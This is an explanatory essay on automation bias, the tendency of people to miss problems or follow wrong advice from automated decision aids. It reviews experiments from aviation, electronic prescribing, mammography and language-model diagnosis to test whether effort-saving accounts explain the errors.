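# Automation bias under low workload and without time pressure: do the findings refute effort-saving explanations?

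## Automation bias and the effort-saving explanation

Automated decision aids are devices and programs that monitor a situation for a person or recommend what to do about it. Examples include engine-warning displays in airliners and software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms or warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. These aids usually improve overall performance, but they also introduce errors. People miss problems that the aid misses and follow its wrong advice, often when the correct information is in plain view. Psychologists call this automation bias, meaning that people use the aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information themselves.

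The usual explanation for automation bias is that relying on the aid saves mental effort. This seems most convincing when people are busy, tired or short of time, but researchers have also found the bias in people who had a single task and set their own pace. Whether those findings refute the explanation depends on its exact claim, which writers have not always made clear.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell checker did not underline it. A commission error is following the aid's advice or alert although it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satellite navigation the wrong way into a one-way street despite the sign. In both cases the person could have caught the mistake. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong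 With Automation Bias?*, treat being able to catch the mistake as part of the concept. In their view, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction with no contradicting evidence available has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias.

Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated system less than some stated standard requires, whether or not an error results. An office worker who is supposed to read every letter through but reads only every third one is complacent even in a week when the spell checker misses nothing. Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate complacency from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably. One practical advantage of keeping them separate is that not every skipped check is a failing, and anyone who calls a person complacent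 has to specify how much checking would have been enough.

### The founding experiment

Concern about these errors grew out of aviation. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots shut down that engine, compared with one quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. The comparison concerned bad advice and left open whether people with an aid also miss things they would otherwise have noticed. Testing that required presenting the same events to people with and without an aid.

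Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Judging by its design and figures, the experiment in Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, is the same one. Eighty undergraduates sat one at a time before a screen with four panels. In one panel, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, a continuous task that took most of their attention. In another, a square crossed a map, and they had to press one of two buttons whenever it passed a coloured triangle. A third panel held gauges, each with its own button to press when the reading entered a red zone. For half the students, the fourth panel showed messages from an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The other students did the same three tasks without the aid.

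The session contained 100 events that called for a response. The aid gave no message on six of them, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the other instruments were always accurate. A student who looked at the right instrument therefore had good reason to overrule the aid.

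Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. Commission errors were therefore common, but there is no control figure for the 65% because students without the aid had no directives to follow, so we can't tell how much the aid increased the number of wrong responses.

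According to the published abstract, the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, and on the unannounced events they clearly did. Across all 100 events, however, Skitka reports about 89 correct responses with the aid and 84 without. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students assigned to supervise it performed almost exactly as well as it did.

The result seems to extend beyond one sample and beyond inexperienced participants. A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs on the same software, produced averages of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded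 them before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The same pilots wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The results of the student experiment were easy to explain as effort-saving because the workload was high. Workload is the demand that a person's tasks make on attention and memory at a given moment. The joystick task was continuous, so looking at a gauge made students' tracking somewhat worse. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, after which students could no longer respond. The eight trials together lasted more than an hour. Students therefore had good reason to let the aid watch the gauges.

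Some of the findings fit the effort-saving explanation less well. If the aid had relieved the students of work, their tracking might have improved, but it did not. The aided students also did not find the tasks easier or report less effort than the others. The finding on reported effort is weaker than it looks, because the questions asked whether students had tried to track better or respond faster on every trial, which measures ambition more than the mental work of checking.

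Students also followed wrong directives at a higher rate than they missed unannounced events, which is surprising if they were simply avoiding work. Checking a directive took one look at the relevant instrument, whereas catching an unannounced event meant continually scanning the gauges and the map, so one might expect the scanning to fail more often. The comparison is rough, because a student could notice a red gauge in passing but could reject a wrong directive only by deciding to look before pressing the button.

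### The aid as a substitute for looking

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out the standard explanation in a 1996 book chapter, *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*. They proposed that people use the aid's messages as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, repeats the phrase. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives adequate answers with little effort. Here the rule would be roughly to do what the aid recommends and to carry on if it gives no alert. With a good aid, this works nearly all the time, but the same rule leads to a commission error when the aid gives a wrong alert and an omission error when it fails to give a needed one.

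This proposal draws on the idea of the "cognitive miser", which Mosier and Skitka took from social psychology. It holds that people use mental effort sparingly and tend to settle a question in the easiest way that seems good enough. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and her co-authors as writing that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." Writers on newer technology have adopted the idea largely unchanged. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* applies it to large language models, arguing that a fluent recommendation reduces the effort a surgeon puts into working out an alternative and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely.

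Researchers proposed trust and shared responsibility early on as rivals to the effort explanation. On the trust explanation, people follow the aid because they believe it is more likely to be right than they are. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)*, Parasuraman and Manzey centered their account of automation bias and complacency on attention, but Jovchevski and colleagues point out that they also attributed both to excessive trust in the system. The shared-responsibility explanation starts from the finding that people tend to put in less effort when a job belongs to a group. Skitka and her co-authors suggested that people may treat the computer as another team member.

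The student experiment gave some support to both rival explanations. Among the 39 aided students in the analysis, those who thought the aid made their responses more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Those who reported handing over responsibility to the aid also committed more of both, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66. However, the students reported this in a questionnaire afterwards, and someone who had relied on the aid to save effort could naturally describe that as handing over responsibility. The evidence on trust is also mixed, because the students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they put its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94% both in announcing events and in giving correct directives.

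Skitka and her colleagues continued to favour the effort explanation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they attributed automation bias in a 2000 paper to limits on how much people can process, rather than to a belief in the authority of computers. But being unable to process more is different from being able to and preferring not to make the effort.

### Limited capacity and aversion to effort

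An effort account is any explanation in which people rely on the aid because it saves them mental work. In the limited-capacity version, people skip checks because other tasks, fatigue or time pressure leave them too little capacity. In the effort-aversion version, people skip checks because they would rather avoid mental work, even when they have capacity to spare. Romeo and Conti make a similar distinction, attributing some aspects of automation bias to limits of attention and working memory, and others to a general tendency to minimise effort when making decisions.

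Medical writers often link automation bias to limited mental capacity. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors when they are handling several tasks at once and have reached the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* argues that overload, complexity and fatigue make overreliance worse because human attention is finite. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is especially pronounced under time pressure. These claims could all be true even if the errors also occur without load, because they imply only that load makes the errors more frequent.

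*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and her colleagues as arguing that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". This description of effort aversion does not require the person to be busy.

Both versions assume that the errors happen because people don't check the aid against independent information. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research that supports this, since people who checked more made fewer commission errors. The same paper also mentions people who opened the relevant information and still went wrong, which neither version explains without some addition.

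The difference between the versions is easiest to see in symbols. On the limited-capacity version, a person has a total capacity *K*, of which other tasks, tiredness and haste take up *D*. A check that needs an amount *v* happens only if it fits into what remains:

*v* ≤ *K* − *D*

On the effort-aversion version the person weighs the check against its likely benefit. Let *p* be the chance, as the person sees it, that the aid is wrong in this case, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* how much the person minds the error, and *c* the mental cost of checking. The check happens only if

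*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

People need not make this calculation consciously, but it shows how demanding the condition can be. If an aid is wrong once in twenty cases and a check always exposes the error, checking is worthwhile only when avoiding an error matters to the person more than twenty times as much as avoiding the effort of a check.

Without other tasks, fatigue or a deadline, *D* in the limited-capacity condition shrinks towards zero, leaving enough capacity for the check, so the errors should largely vanish. People would still miss about 3% of events, as the unaided students did, since people overlook things even without an aid. In the effort-aversion condition, *c* may fall because checking no longer interrupts anything else, but it does not fall to zero. It stays high when verification complexity is high, meaning that checking the aid takes a lot of information and reasoning. Effort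 aversion therefore predicts that errors will persist when checking means working through a patient's full record and will become rare when a glance is enough. It also predicts fewer errors when people have more to lose, and more when they have learned that the aid is rarely wrong.

Neither prediction is quite that clear-cut. A defender of limited capacity can reply that a single task may be hard enough to overload a person by itself. If *v* alone exceeds *K*, the person remains overloaded even without the other tasks. Romeo and Conti, drawing on an earlier review, tie automation bias more closely to cognitive load than to multitasking as such, which is consistent with this reply. The effort-aversion explanation is too flexible, because almost any skipped check can be attributed to a high *c* after the fact. It therefore needs some measure of the effort of checking that does not rely on the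 errors themselves.

The definition of automation bias further complicates the dispute. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors by an operator with an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. If so, the cases that best fit the limited-capacity version of the effort-saving explanation are the least clear examples of the bias.

### How experiments remove load

The simplest way to lower workload is a single-task condition, in which the aided task is the only one the person has to do. Researchers remove time pressure by making the task self-paced, so that the person decides when to answer and has no deadline or reward for speed. A fair test of the limited-capacity version needs both, since someone with only one task but ten seconds to do it may still be short of capacity. A participant with forty self-paced cases may still rush in order to go home, but that is a choice about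 effort and time, which effort aversion explains better than a lack of capacity does.

Experiments also differ in how often the aid fails. In the student experiment, it failed on 12 of 100 events, after an explicit warning, and a student who caught one failure had reason to be more careful about the next. In a first-failure design, the aid is right many times and then wrong once, so the experimenter sees how people behave after a run of good advice, before any bad advice has made them more careful. This matters because, as Romeo and Conti note, the first failure in particular can sharply reduce trust.

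The design yields only one observation per participant, and the result depends heavily on which case the experimenter chose for the failure. People also learn from a long run of correct advice that *p* is small. Someone who then accepts the wrong answer without checking may have found the check too laborious or may have come to believe that the aid does not make mistakes, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the error alone.

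## Errors found when people had one task and set their own pace

The limited-capacity version predicts that errors will mostly disappear when people have only the aided task to do, and the first experiments to test this supported it. For years afterwards, the common view in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, was that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

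### Watching a single display

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work through four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice the malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

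After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine performed steadily were catching only about 33% of its failures, far fewer than the people whose routine varied in performance. The steady group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so predictability seems to have made people worse at monitoring even when the machine performed poorly.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures, however the routine's reliability varied. Their monitoring suffered only when they had other work. If a general belief in the machine were the cause, it should have dulled monitoring in both cases, because people can learn that a steady routine behaves predictably whether or not they also have fuel to manage.

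Repeated failures may have kept the participants alert, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used an early first-failure design in which the automation failed only once. One group handled tracking, fuel and engine monitoring together, a second group only monitored, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People with all three tasks noticed the single failure less often than people noticed engine malfunctions under manual control. Those who only monitored generally caught it.

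The government researchers Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had raised the same worry about air traffic control some years earlier. In *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task*, they asked whether controllers who relied on computer alerts would become less able to notice the computer's rare failures. They compared people with and without computer aiding on a simulated controller's display. The aided participants, who had nothing else to do, still caught nearly all the failures.

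These experiments removed the other tasks but not the time pressure, because participants did not control when a malfunction appeared and had to notice it in time. The good results therefore support the limited-capacity explanation more strongly, since people did well even though they could not slow down. However, the flight simulations tested only omission errors. The automated routine gave no advice that anyone could wrongly follow, and participants could find what it had missed by looking at the display. The simulations therefore could not show how a person with a single task judges whether to believe a wrong recommendation.

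### The 2017 review

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared the common view with the published evidence. They searched nine databases for work from 1983 to 2015, found 890 papers and kept 40, six of them from health care. Each study had to involve people who made errors while doing a task with automated help, and who could have checked the automation and done the task by hand. Lyell and Coiera grouped the tasks by type, noted whether participants were doing anything else, and rated how complex each task was to verify.

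Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic tasks, in which a person has to work out what is wrong from several pieces of information, and Lyell and Coiera rated them high in verification complexity. Monitoring tasks, the kind Parasuraman and his colleagues had used, rarely produced the bias when they were the only task. The older experiments could therefore be sound, and the mistake would be generalising from monitoring to every kind of aided work.

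The review concludes that automation bias is associated with the cognitive load of the decision, and that doing several tasks at once is only one source of that load. It does not say that people under no load showed the bias. A defender of the limited-capacity explanation can therefore still reply that the diagnostic tasks alone were enough to overload people.

Few of the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than in a control condition without it. People misdiagnose patients even without software, so a high error rate with a faulty aid could mostly reflect a hard task. Lyell and Coiera also selected studies in which people had made errors, so their review can show that automation bias occurs in single tasks but is a poor guide to how often. Unlike monitoring, the single tasks in which they found it were diagnostic and laborious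 to check, and a comparison across unrelated studies cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### Prescribing with a faulty aid

Lyell, Coiera and five colleagues supplied the missing control condition in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 students in the final two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe medicines for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient came with a brief history and a list of medicines, similar to what a junior doctor might receive when admitting someone to a ward. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students had to prescribe everything on the list except medicines they believed to be errors.

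The aid was an alert that appeared after a student entered a prescription. In three of the scenarios it worked correctly and warned only about the dangerous medicine. In another three it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. In the last three there was no aid, and the students knew that nothing was checking their work. The researchers also used three types of scenario. Simple ones had three medicines and six relevant pieces of information in total, complex ones had eight medicines and seventeen pieces, and the third type was a simple scenario with an interruption. Each student did one scenario for each of the nine combinations of aid condition and scenario type, and the researchers randomised which patient went with which combination.

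The students had good reason to check. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the built-in drug reference if it disagreed with an alert. Students could open the reference, a standard Australian handbook, from the prescribing screens and from the alert. It contained the information they needed to recognise both the dangerous medicine and the false warning.

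The percentages below are shares of students. An omission error here means prescribing the dangerous medicine. A commission error means not prescribing a safe medicine that the false alert had flagged or, where there was no false alert, not prescribing a comparable safe medicine.

| Scenario | Omission errors: no aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid | Commission errors: no aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
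|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

In every row, students made more errors of both kinds with incorrect aid than with no aid, and all six differences passed the researchers' strict significance threshold. The commission figures are especially useful because the earlier flight experiment with undergraduates had no baseline for its own. In a simple scenario, about one student in thirty left out the safe medicine when they had no aid, and more than two in three did so after a false alert. Very few of the errors after a false alert can have come from students who would have made them anyway.

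The size of the effect is also close to what Skitka and her colleagues found under heavy workload. Their aided students followed 65% of wrong directives, and the medical students followed 69% of false alerts in simple scenarios. Omission errors rose by about 38 percentage points with the aid in the flight task and by about 33 in the simple prescribing scenarios. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but there is no sign in these results that the bias nearly disappears without the joystick and the ten-second limit.

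The design probably raised the error rates, because the false alert and the missing alert always came together in the same scenario. A student who had just dealt with a warning could easily think they had found the problem in that patient's list and stop looking for another. The false alert may therefore have contributed to the extra omission errors, along with the missing alert about the real danger.

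The commission errors have a different complication. To get past an alert, students had to either remove the medicine or override the warning and give a reason, so obeying was slightly less work than disagreeing. Obeying may also have looked safer, because a medical student who isn't sure whether a drug will harm a patient may prefer to leave it out, and an alert is a reason to be unsure. That student is weighing two possible mistakes, not simply saving effort, although opening the reference would have settled the question.

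The students sometimes overrode the aid. In 8.3% of the scenarios with a working aid, they overrode correct alerts and so prescribed the dangerous medicine. Some explained that the patient was already taking the drug or needed it for their condition. Others rejected false alerts after finding nothing in the reference to support them. The students had trouble telling correct alerts from false ones, and they accepted false alerts far more often than they rejected correct ones.

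### Whether the students had capacity to spare

The experiment is relevant to the limited-capacity version only if the students were not overloaded. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) reanalysed the experiment in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* and state that the students faced no imposed time limits and no competing demands on their attention. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. The middle half of the times for simple scenarios ran from 1 minute 42 seconds to just over 4 minutes, a spread one would expect from people working at their own speed.

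The researchers also did not reward speed. They offered two cinema vouchers and a certificate for taking part. A student could still hurry to leave sooner, and since the prescriptions were fictional, hurrying would not harm anyone.

Fatigue is harder to rule out, because the researchers did not report measuring it. At the median speeds, nine scenarios would take a little over half an hour, which is unlikely to exhaust people whose average age was 24. But some students may have started tired, after poor sleep or a day on the wards.

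The students had to enter prescriptions as well as judge them, and entering them took some care, so a defender of limited capacity might also question whether this was really one task. Of the 1,049 prescribing errors in the experiment, 314 were unrelated to the planted dangers or the false alerts, and most of these were copying slips. But the students did the same copying when they had no aid, and 54% of them still caught the dangerous medicine in simple scenarios, compared with only 21% when they had the faulty aid. The faulty aid therefore led students to miss the error in at least a third of cases, although comparable work without it had left them enough capacity to catch it.

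The task was also hard without an aid. Nearly half of the unaided students missed the dangerous medicine, even though they knew no aid was checking for it. More than half of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. By contrast, unaided students in the flight experiment missed hardly any of the corresponding events.

Extra load did not produce more errors, though it should have if limited capacity was the problem. When the aid was wrong, students made slightly fewer errors of both kinds in complex scenarios than in simple ones, but the differences were not significant. Interruptions had no significant effect either. They appeared while a student was viewing drug information and required a dose calculation. To do it, the student had to find three pieces of information and hold them in memory before returning to the prescription.

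These null results are weaker evidence than they seem because, as the researchers accept, the difference in complexity may have been too small to matter. Harder scenarios should have led students without an aid to miss more of the dangerous medicines, but the figure rose only from 45.8% to 48.3%. The students rated the complex scenarios as more demanding, but the only significant effect of complexity was that unaided students left out more safe medicines.

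Other experiments on difficulty have had mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* contrasts its own result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which harder monitoring did lead to worse performance. Their easier task used gauges with the danger zones marked, while the harder one showed raw numbers and required people to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Goddard and colleagues gave prescribing questions to general practitioners and found that difficult questions led to more wrong answers when the doctors worked without the aid, but not to more commission errors when they had it. This experiment is a better test of difficulty than the one with medical students, because difficulty demonstrably affected the doctors' unaided work.

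The interruptions may have been too mild to have an effect. Half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so students could see where they had left off, and they had ample time to resume. The researchers note that more demanding competing tasks in a clinic might have produced a different outcome. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that automation bias occurs without competing tasks or a deadline, but only weak evidence that adding them would make no difference.

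### Mammograms and electrocardiograms

Medical researchers had found similar errors before the prescribing experiment. In breast screening, software can mark suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to examine, but the reader still has to search the whole image because the software misses some cancers. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that readers using the software detected only 21% of the cancers it had failed to mark, compared with 46% for readers without it.

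These are omission errors in a task that consists of examining images, and the study includes the unaided comparison that many others lack. The share of missed cancers rose from 54% to 79%, a smaller rise than among the medical students but from a similar starting point. The result also shows that experienced people make these errors too. It does not show that the readers were rested or could take as long as they liked, and routine screening, in which readers work through many films, is not obviously light work.

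Alberdi et al. (2009) later reviewed the explanations for such effects and tried to broaden them, partly because researchers were using so many overlapping labels, including complacency, over-reliance and computer-induced confirmation bias. The mammogram result fits several of these explanations. A reader who sees no mark may search less carefully, or search just as carefully but give less weight to a faint shadow that the software did not mark.

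Doctors can make the corresponding error of commission when reading electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. Many machines print a diagnosis along with the tracing, and a doctor may accept the diagnosis even though the tracing contradicts it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites work by Bogun and colleagues (2004) on misdiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, as evidence that this happens. A misdiagnosis in practice shows that the error matters to patients, but it doesn't help us decide between limited capacity and other explanations unless someone also recorded how busy the doctor was.

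### Advice from newer AI systems

In recent studies the aid is often a large language model, which can offer a complete diagnosis with reasons, whereas older software offered an alert or a mark. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested whether wrong recommendations would worsen the diagnoses of physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. The trial ran between June and August 2025. All the physicians had training in the use of AI, and they could choose whether to use the model. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the summary of a talk, Qazi (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the model gave a confident but incorrect diagnosis.

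The two accounts give different baselines for the drop. In the talk summary, the baseline is unassisted physicians, but the trial's stated objective was a comparison with physicians who received error-free advice. The difference matters because people given bad advice would do worse than people given good advice even if the bad advice did no harm. In the prescribing experiment's simple scenarios, omission errors were about 72 percentage points more common with the wrong aid than with the correct one, but only about 33 points more common than with no aid. If the trial's objective describes the comparison correctly, some unknown part of the 14-point drop is due to the lack of good advice.

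The trial was also not a study of self-paced work. Physicians who can choose whether to consult a model may still have a fixed period in which to finish their cases. Voluntary use does make the result more interesting, because nothing obliged these physicians to read the advice that misled them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) has a clearer baseline because its 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions without help and again with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. But physicians who disagreed with a wrong answer from the model often accepted it anyway. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one.

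These physicians had already worked out their own answers, so accepting the model's answer could not save them that work, though it could still save them the work of resolving the disagreement. The effect of the citations is harder to interpret because the participants themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Physicians whom the model had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support in the source, in which case the citation did not cause all of the persuasion.

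*AI Consilium* (2026), in its survey of physician trials, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians judged written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. Their diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The same survey reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer over them. Consulting an aid does not always save time, although it may still save some thinking.

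Two recent studies of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial, in which the same pathologists worked both with and without the AI system. Across 5,264 observations with AI assistance, accuracy fell in 32, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the 120 in which the system was wrong, the only ones where pathologists could have adopted a wrong output. Even the 10% rate is far below the rates among the medical students.

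*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure directly and found automation bias in about 7% of cases, counting only its purest form. If limited capacity were the main cause, hurried pathologists should have shown the bias more often. They did not, though the paper warns that there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. Time pressure did seem to make the errors worse, because hurried participants aligned their answers more closely with the wrong output. This gives the limited-capacity explanation some support for the size of the errors, but not for how often people make them.

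It is unclear why pathologists do so much better than medical students or readers of mammograms. One possible reason is that they are experts who examine the tissue whether or not they trust the software, so their normal work also checks its output. A student who doubts an alert has to leave the prescription and read about a drug. The studies also count different things, so differences in definition may explain part of the gap. Whatever the reasons, people with only one task do not all show the same amount of automation bias.

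In the laboratory study *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), participants did the very simple task of sorting shapes, with an aid of high or low reliability or with none. They sought help more often when the shapes were hard to classify, and the aid then influenced them more. They processed information less efficiently when the aid's cues were wrong than when they were correct. These results fit the idea that people rely on an aid when judging for themselves takes a lot of effort, but the experiment measured processing efficiency, which can fall even when a person checks the cue and rejects it.

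### Which studies meet the low-load conditions

The table lists the conditions in each study as far as they are known. "Unclear" means there is no firm basis for counting a condition as present or absent.

| Study | Number of tasks | Deadline | Participants' state | Labour of checking | Unaided control | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, full simulation | Three | Machine set the pace | Unclear | Low | Unclear | About 67% of failures missed with constant reliability |
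| Parasuraman and colleagues, monitoring only | One | Machine set the pace | Unclear | Low | Unclear | Few failures missed |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, monitoring only | One | Machine set the pace | Unclear | Low | Manual control | Most people caught the single failure |
| Thackray and Touchstone | One | Machine set the pace | Unclear | Low | Yes | Few failures missed |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, simple scenarios | One | None | Fatigue not measured | Moderate to high | Yes | Omission 46% unaided, 79% with wrong aid; commission 3% and 69% |
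| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | One | Unclear | Unclear | High | Yes | Unmarked cancers missed: 54% unaided, 79% aided |
| Qazi, language-model advice | One | Unclear | Unclear | High | Accounts differ | Accuracy 14 points lower with wrong advice |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | One | Unclear | Unclear | High | Yes | Wrong advice accepted: 65% with a supporting citation, 8% without |
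| *Stuck on Suggestions* | One | Varied by the researchers | Unclear | Moderate | Unclear | About 7% |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | One | Unclear | Unclear | Moderate | Yes | 12 harmful adoptions; aid wrong in 120 observations |

Only the prescribing experiment clearly combines a single task, no deadlines and an unaided control with high rates of both kinds of error. The case against the limited-capacity version therefore depends heavily on 120 medical students and one simulated prescribing system. The experiment suits the purpose well, and its large effects recur in all three types of scenario. However, the same people completed all three types in the same session, so the results are not three separate replications.

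The mammogram study and the language-model trials support the broader claim that automated advice misleads trained people who have one case in front of them, but they do not establish that those people were under no time pressure. The review by Lyell and Coiera needs the same care, since "single task" in its conclusion refers to the number of tasks, not the time available.

No study in the table establishes that its participants were well rested, though this is a reasonable guess for the prescribing students, given their age and the short session. A direct test would record how much participants had slept and give them one aided task with no deadline. A second group would do the same task tired or in a hurry, to show how much of the bias remains without those pressures.

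## The argument that these findings count against effort accounts

The medical students in the prescribing experiment had one task and no deadline, yet about two in three followed a false alert. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people rely on aids because they are too busy to check them, and it suggests a broader argument against effort accounts. If people rely on an aid to save scarce mental capacity, they should make more errors when they have extra tasks, are tired or are short of time. Without these pressures, they should make about as many errors as people who have no aid. But the errors persist without the pressures, and adding the pressures often does not increase them. According to this argument, people must therefore be relying on the aid for some other reason.

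The argument rests on two predictions that can fail separately. Let *U* be the error rate of people who work without an aid and without pressure, and let *A* be the errors that a faulty aid adds. Under pressure, people without an aid make errors at some other rate, *U′*, and a faulty aid may do more damage than before. Let *X* be that further damage. The error rates with a faulty aid are then

without pressure: *U* + *A*

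under pressure: *U′* + *A* + *X*

The strict version of the limited-capacity account holds that automation bias does nearly all its damage when people are under strain. A milder version holds only that strain adds to the damage. The prescribing experiment found a large effect even without added strain, which counts against the strict version. It provides much less evidence about the milder one, because its interruptions and harder scenarios may have been too mild to strain anyone.

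Estimating *X* requires four error rates, measured with and without the aid, both under pressure and without it. A rise in errors among people with an aid is not enough to estimate it, because hurried or tired people also make more mistakes without one. Few of the experiments on fatigue and time pressure provide all four rates.

### Sleep loss

Researchers in Berlin tested the prediction about fatigue in an experiment published in 2011. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a valve or something else broke, an alarm came on and a counter showed how much time had passed. The student had to work out the cause, order the matching repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

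An automated aid could supply the diagnosis and, for half the students, carry out the remaining steps once they confirmed them. Students could check a diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, valve flows and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another, a week earlier or later, from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. Over the two sessions, the aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly before giving its first wrong diagnosis late in the second session. Half the students were rested when this happened, and half were short of sleep. The researchers had told all of them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

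Seven of the 16 rested students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who had been awake all night. The students had also checked more at night throughout the experiment. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair instead of 19.6. Their reactions were also slower at night, which might explain the extra three seconds but does not explain the extra readings.

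The aid clearly caused most of the errors in the rested group, since the students' first repair order was right for 92% to 96% of faults in the blocks without it. The seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had also skipped checks. They had looked at 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who caught it had looked at all of them. The seven had been checking less and less over the preceding hours, while the nine had stayed careful.

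This is the reverse of what the limited-capacity version predicts, and the researchers had thought it plausible that sleepy people would check less to save effort. A defender of the limited-capacity version can answer with Hockey's compensatory control model (1997), on which tired people protect the goals they care about most by trying harder and letting less important work slide. The data fit this model well. Students rated their effort higher at night, and they became slower at a side task that required clicking an icon to confirm a radio link. They seem to have freed capacity for checking by giving less to other work.

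That reply preserves the claim that capacity is limited, but it weakens limited capacity as an explanation of automation bias. If exhausted people still have the capacity to check, then the rested students who skipped checks had it too, and the two groups differed in how much effort they chose to make.

The result is also hard to explain by effort aversion. Mental work usually feels more unpleasant when people are tired, so tired people should skip more checks. The researchers suggested two reasons why this did not happen. Students who knew they were impaired may have become more cautious, which fits other findings that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks. Or checking may have helped them stay awake, so the effort was partly a benefit. Both suggestions are compatible with effort aversion, but only because that explanation is so flexible.

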